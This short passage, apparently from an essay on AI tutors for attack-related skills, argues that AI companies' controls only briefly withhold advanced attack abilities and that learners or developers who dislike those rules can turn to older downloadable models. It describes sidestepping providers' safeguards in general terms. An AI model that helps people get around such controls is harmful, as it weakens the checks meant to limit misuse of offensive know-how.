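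AI companies' controls may keep the most advanced attack abilities from the public for some months, but that delay matters less for a tutor, because older models can explain most of what a beginners' course leaves out. The controls can't keep a student within an introductory course, since she can ask an older downloadable model for the next lesson, and a developer who dislikes the companies' rules can build a tutor on one.
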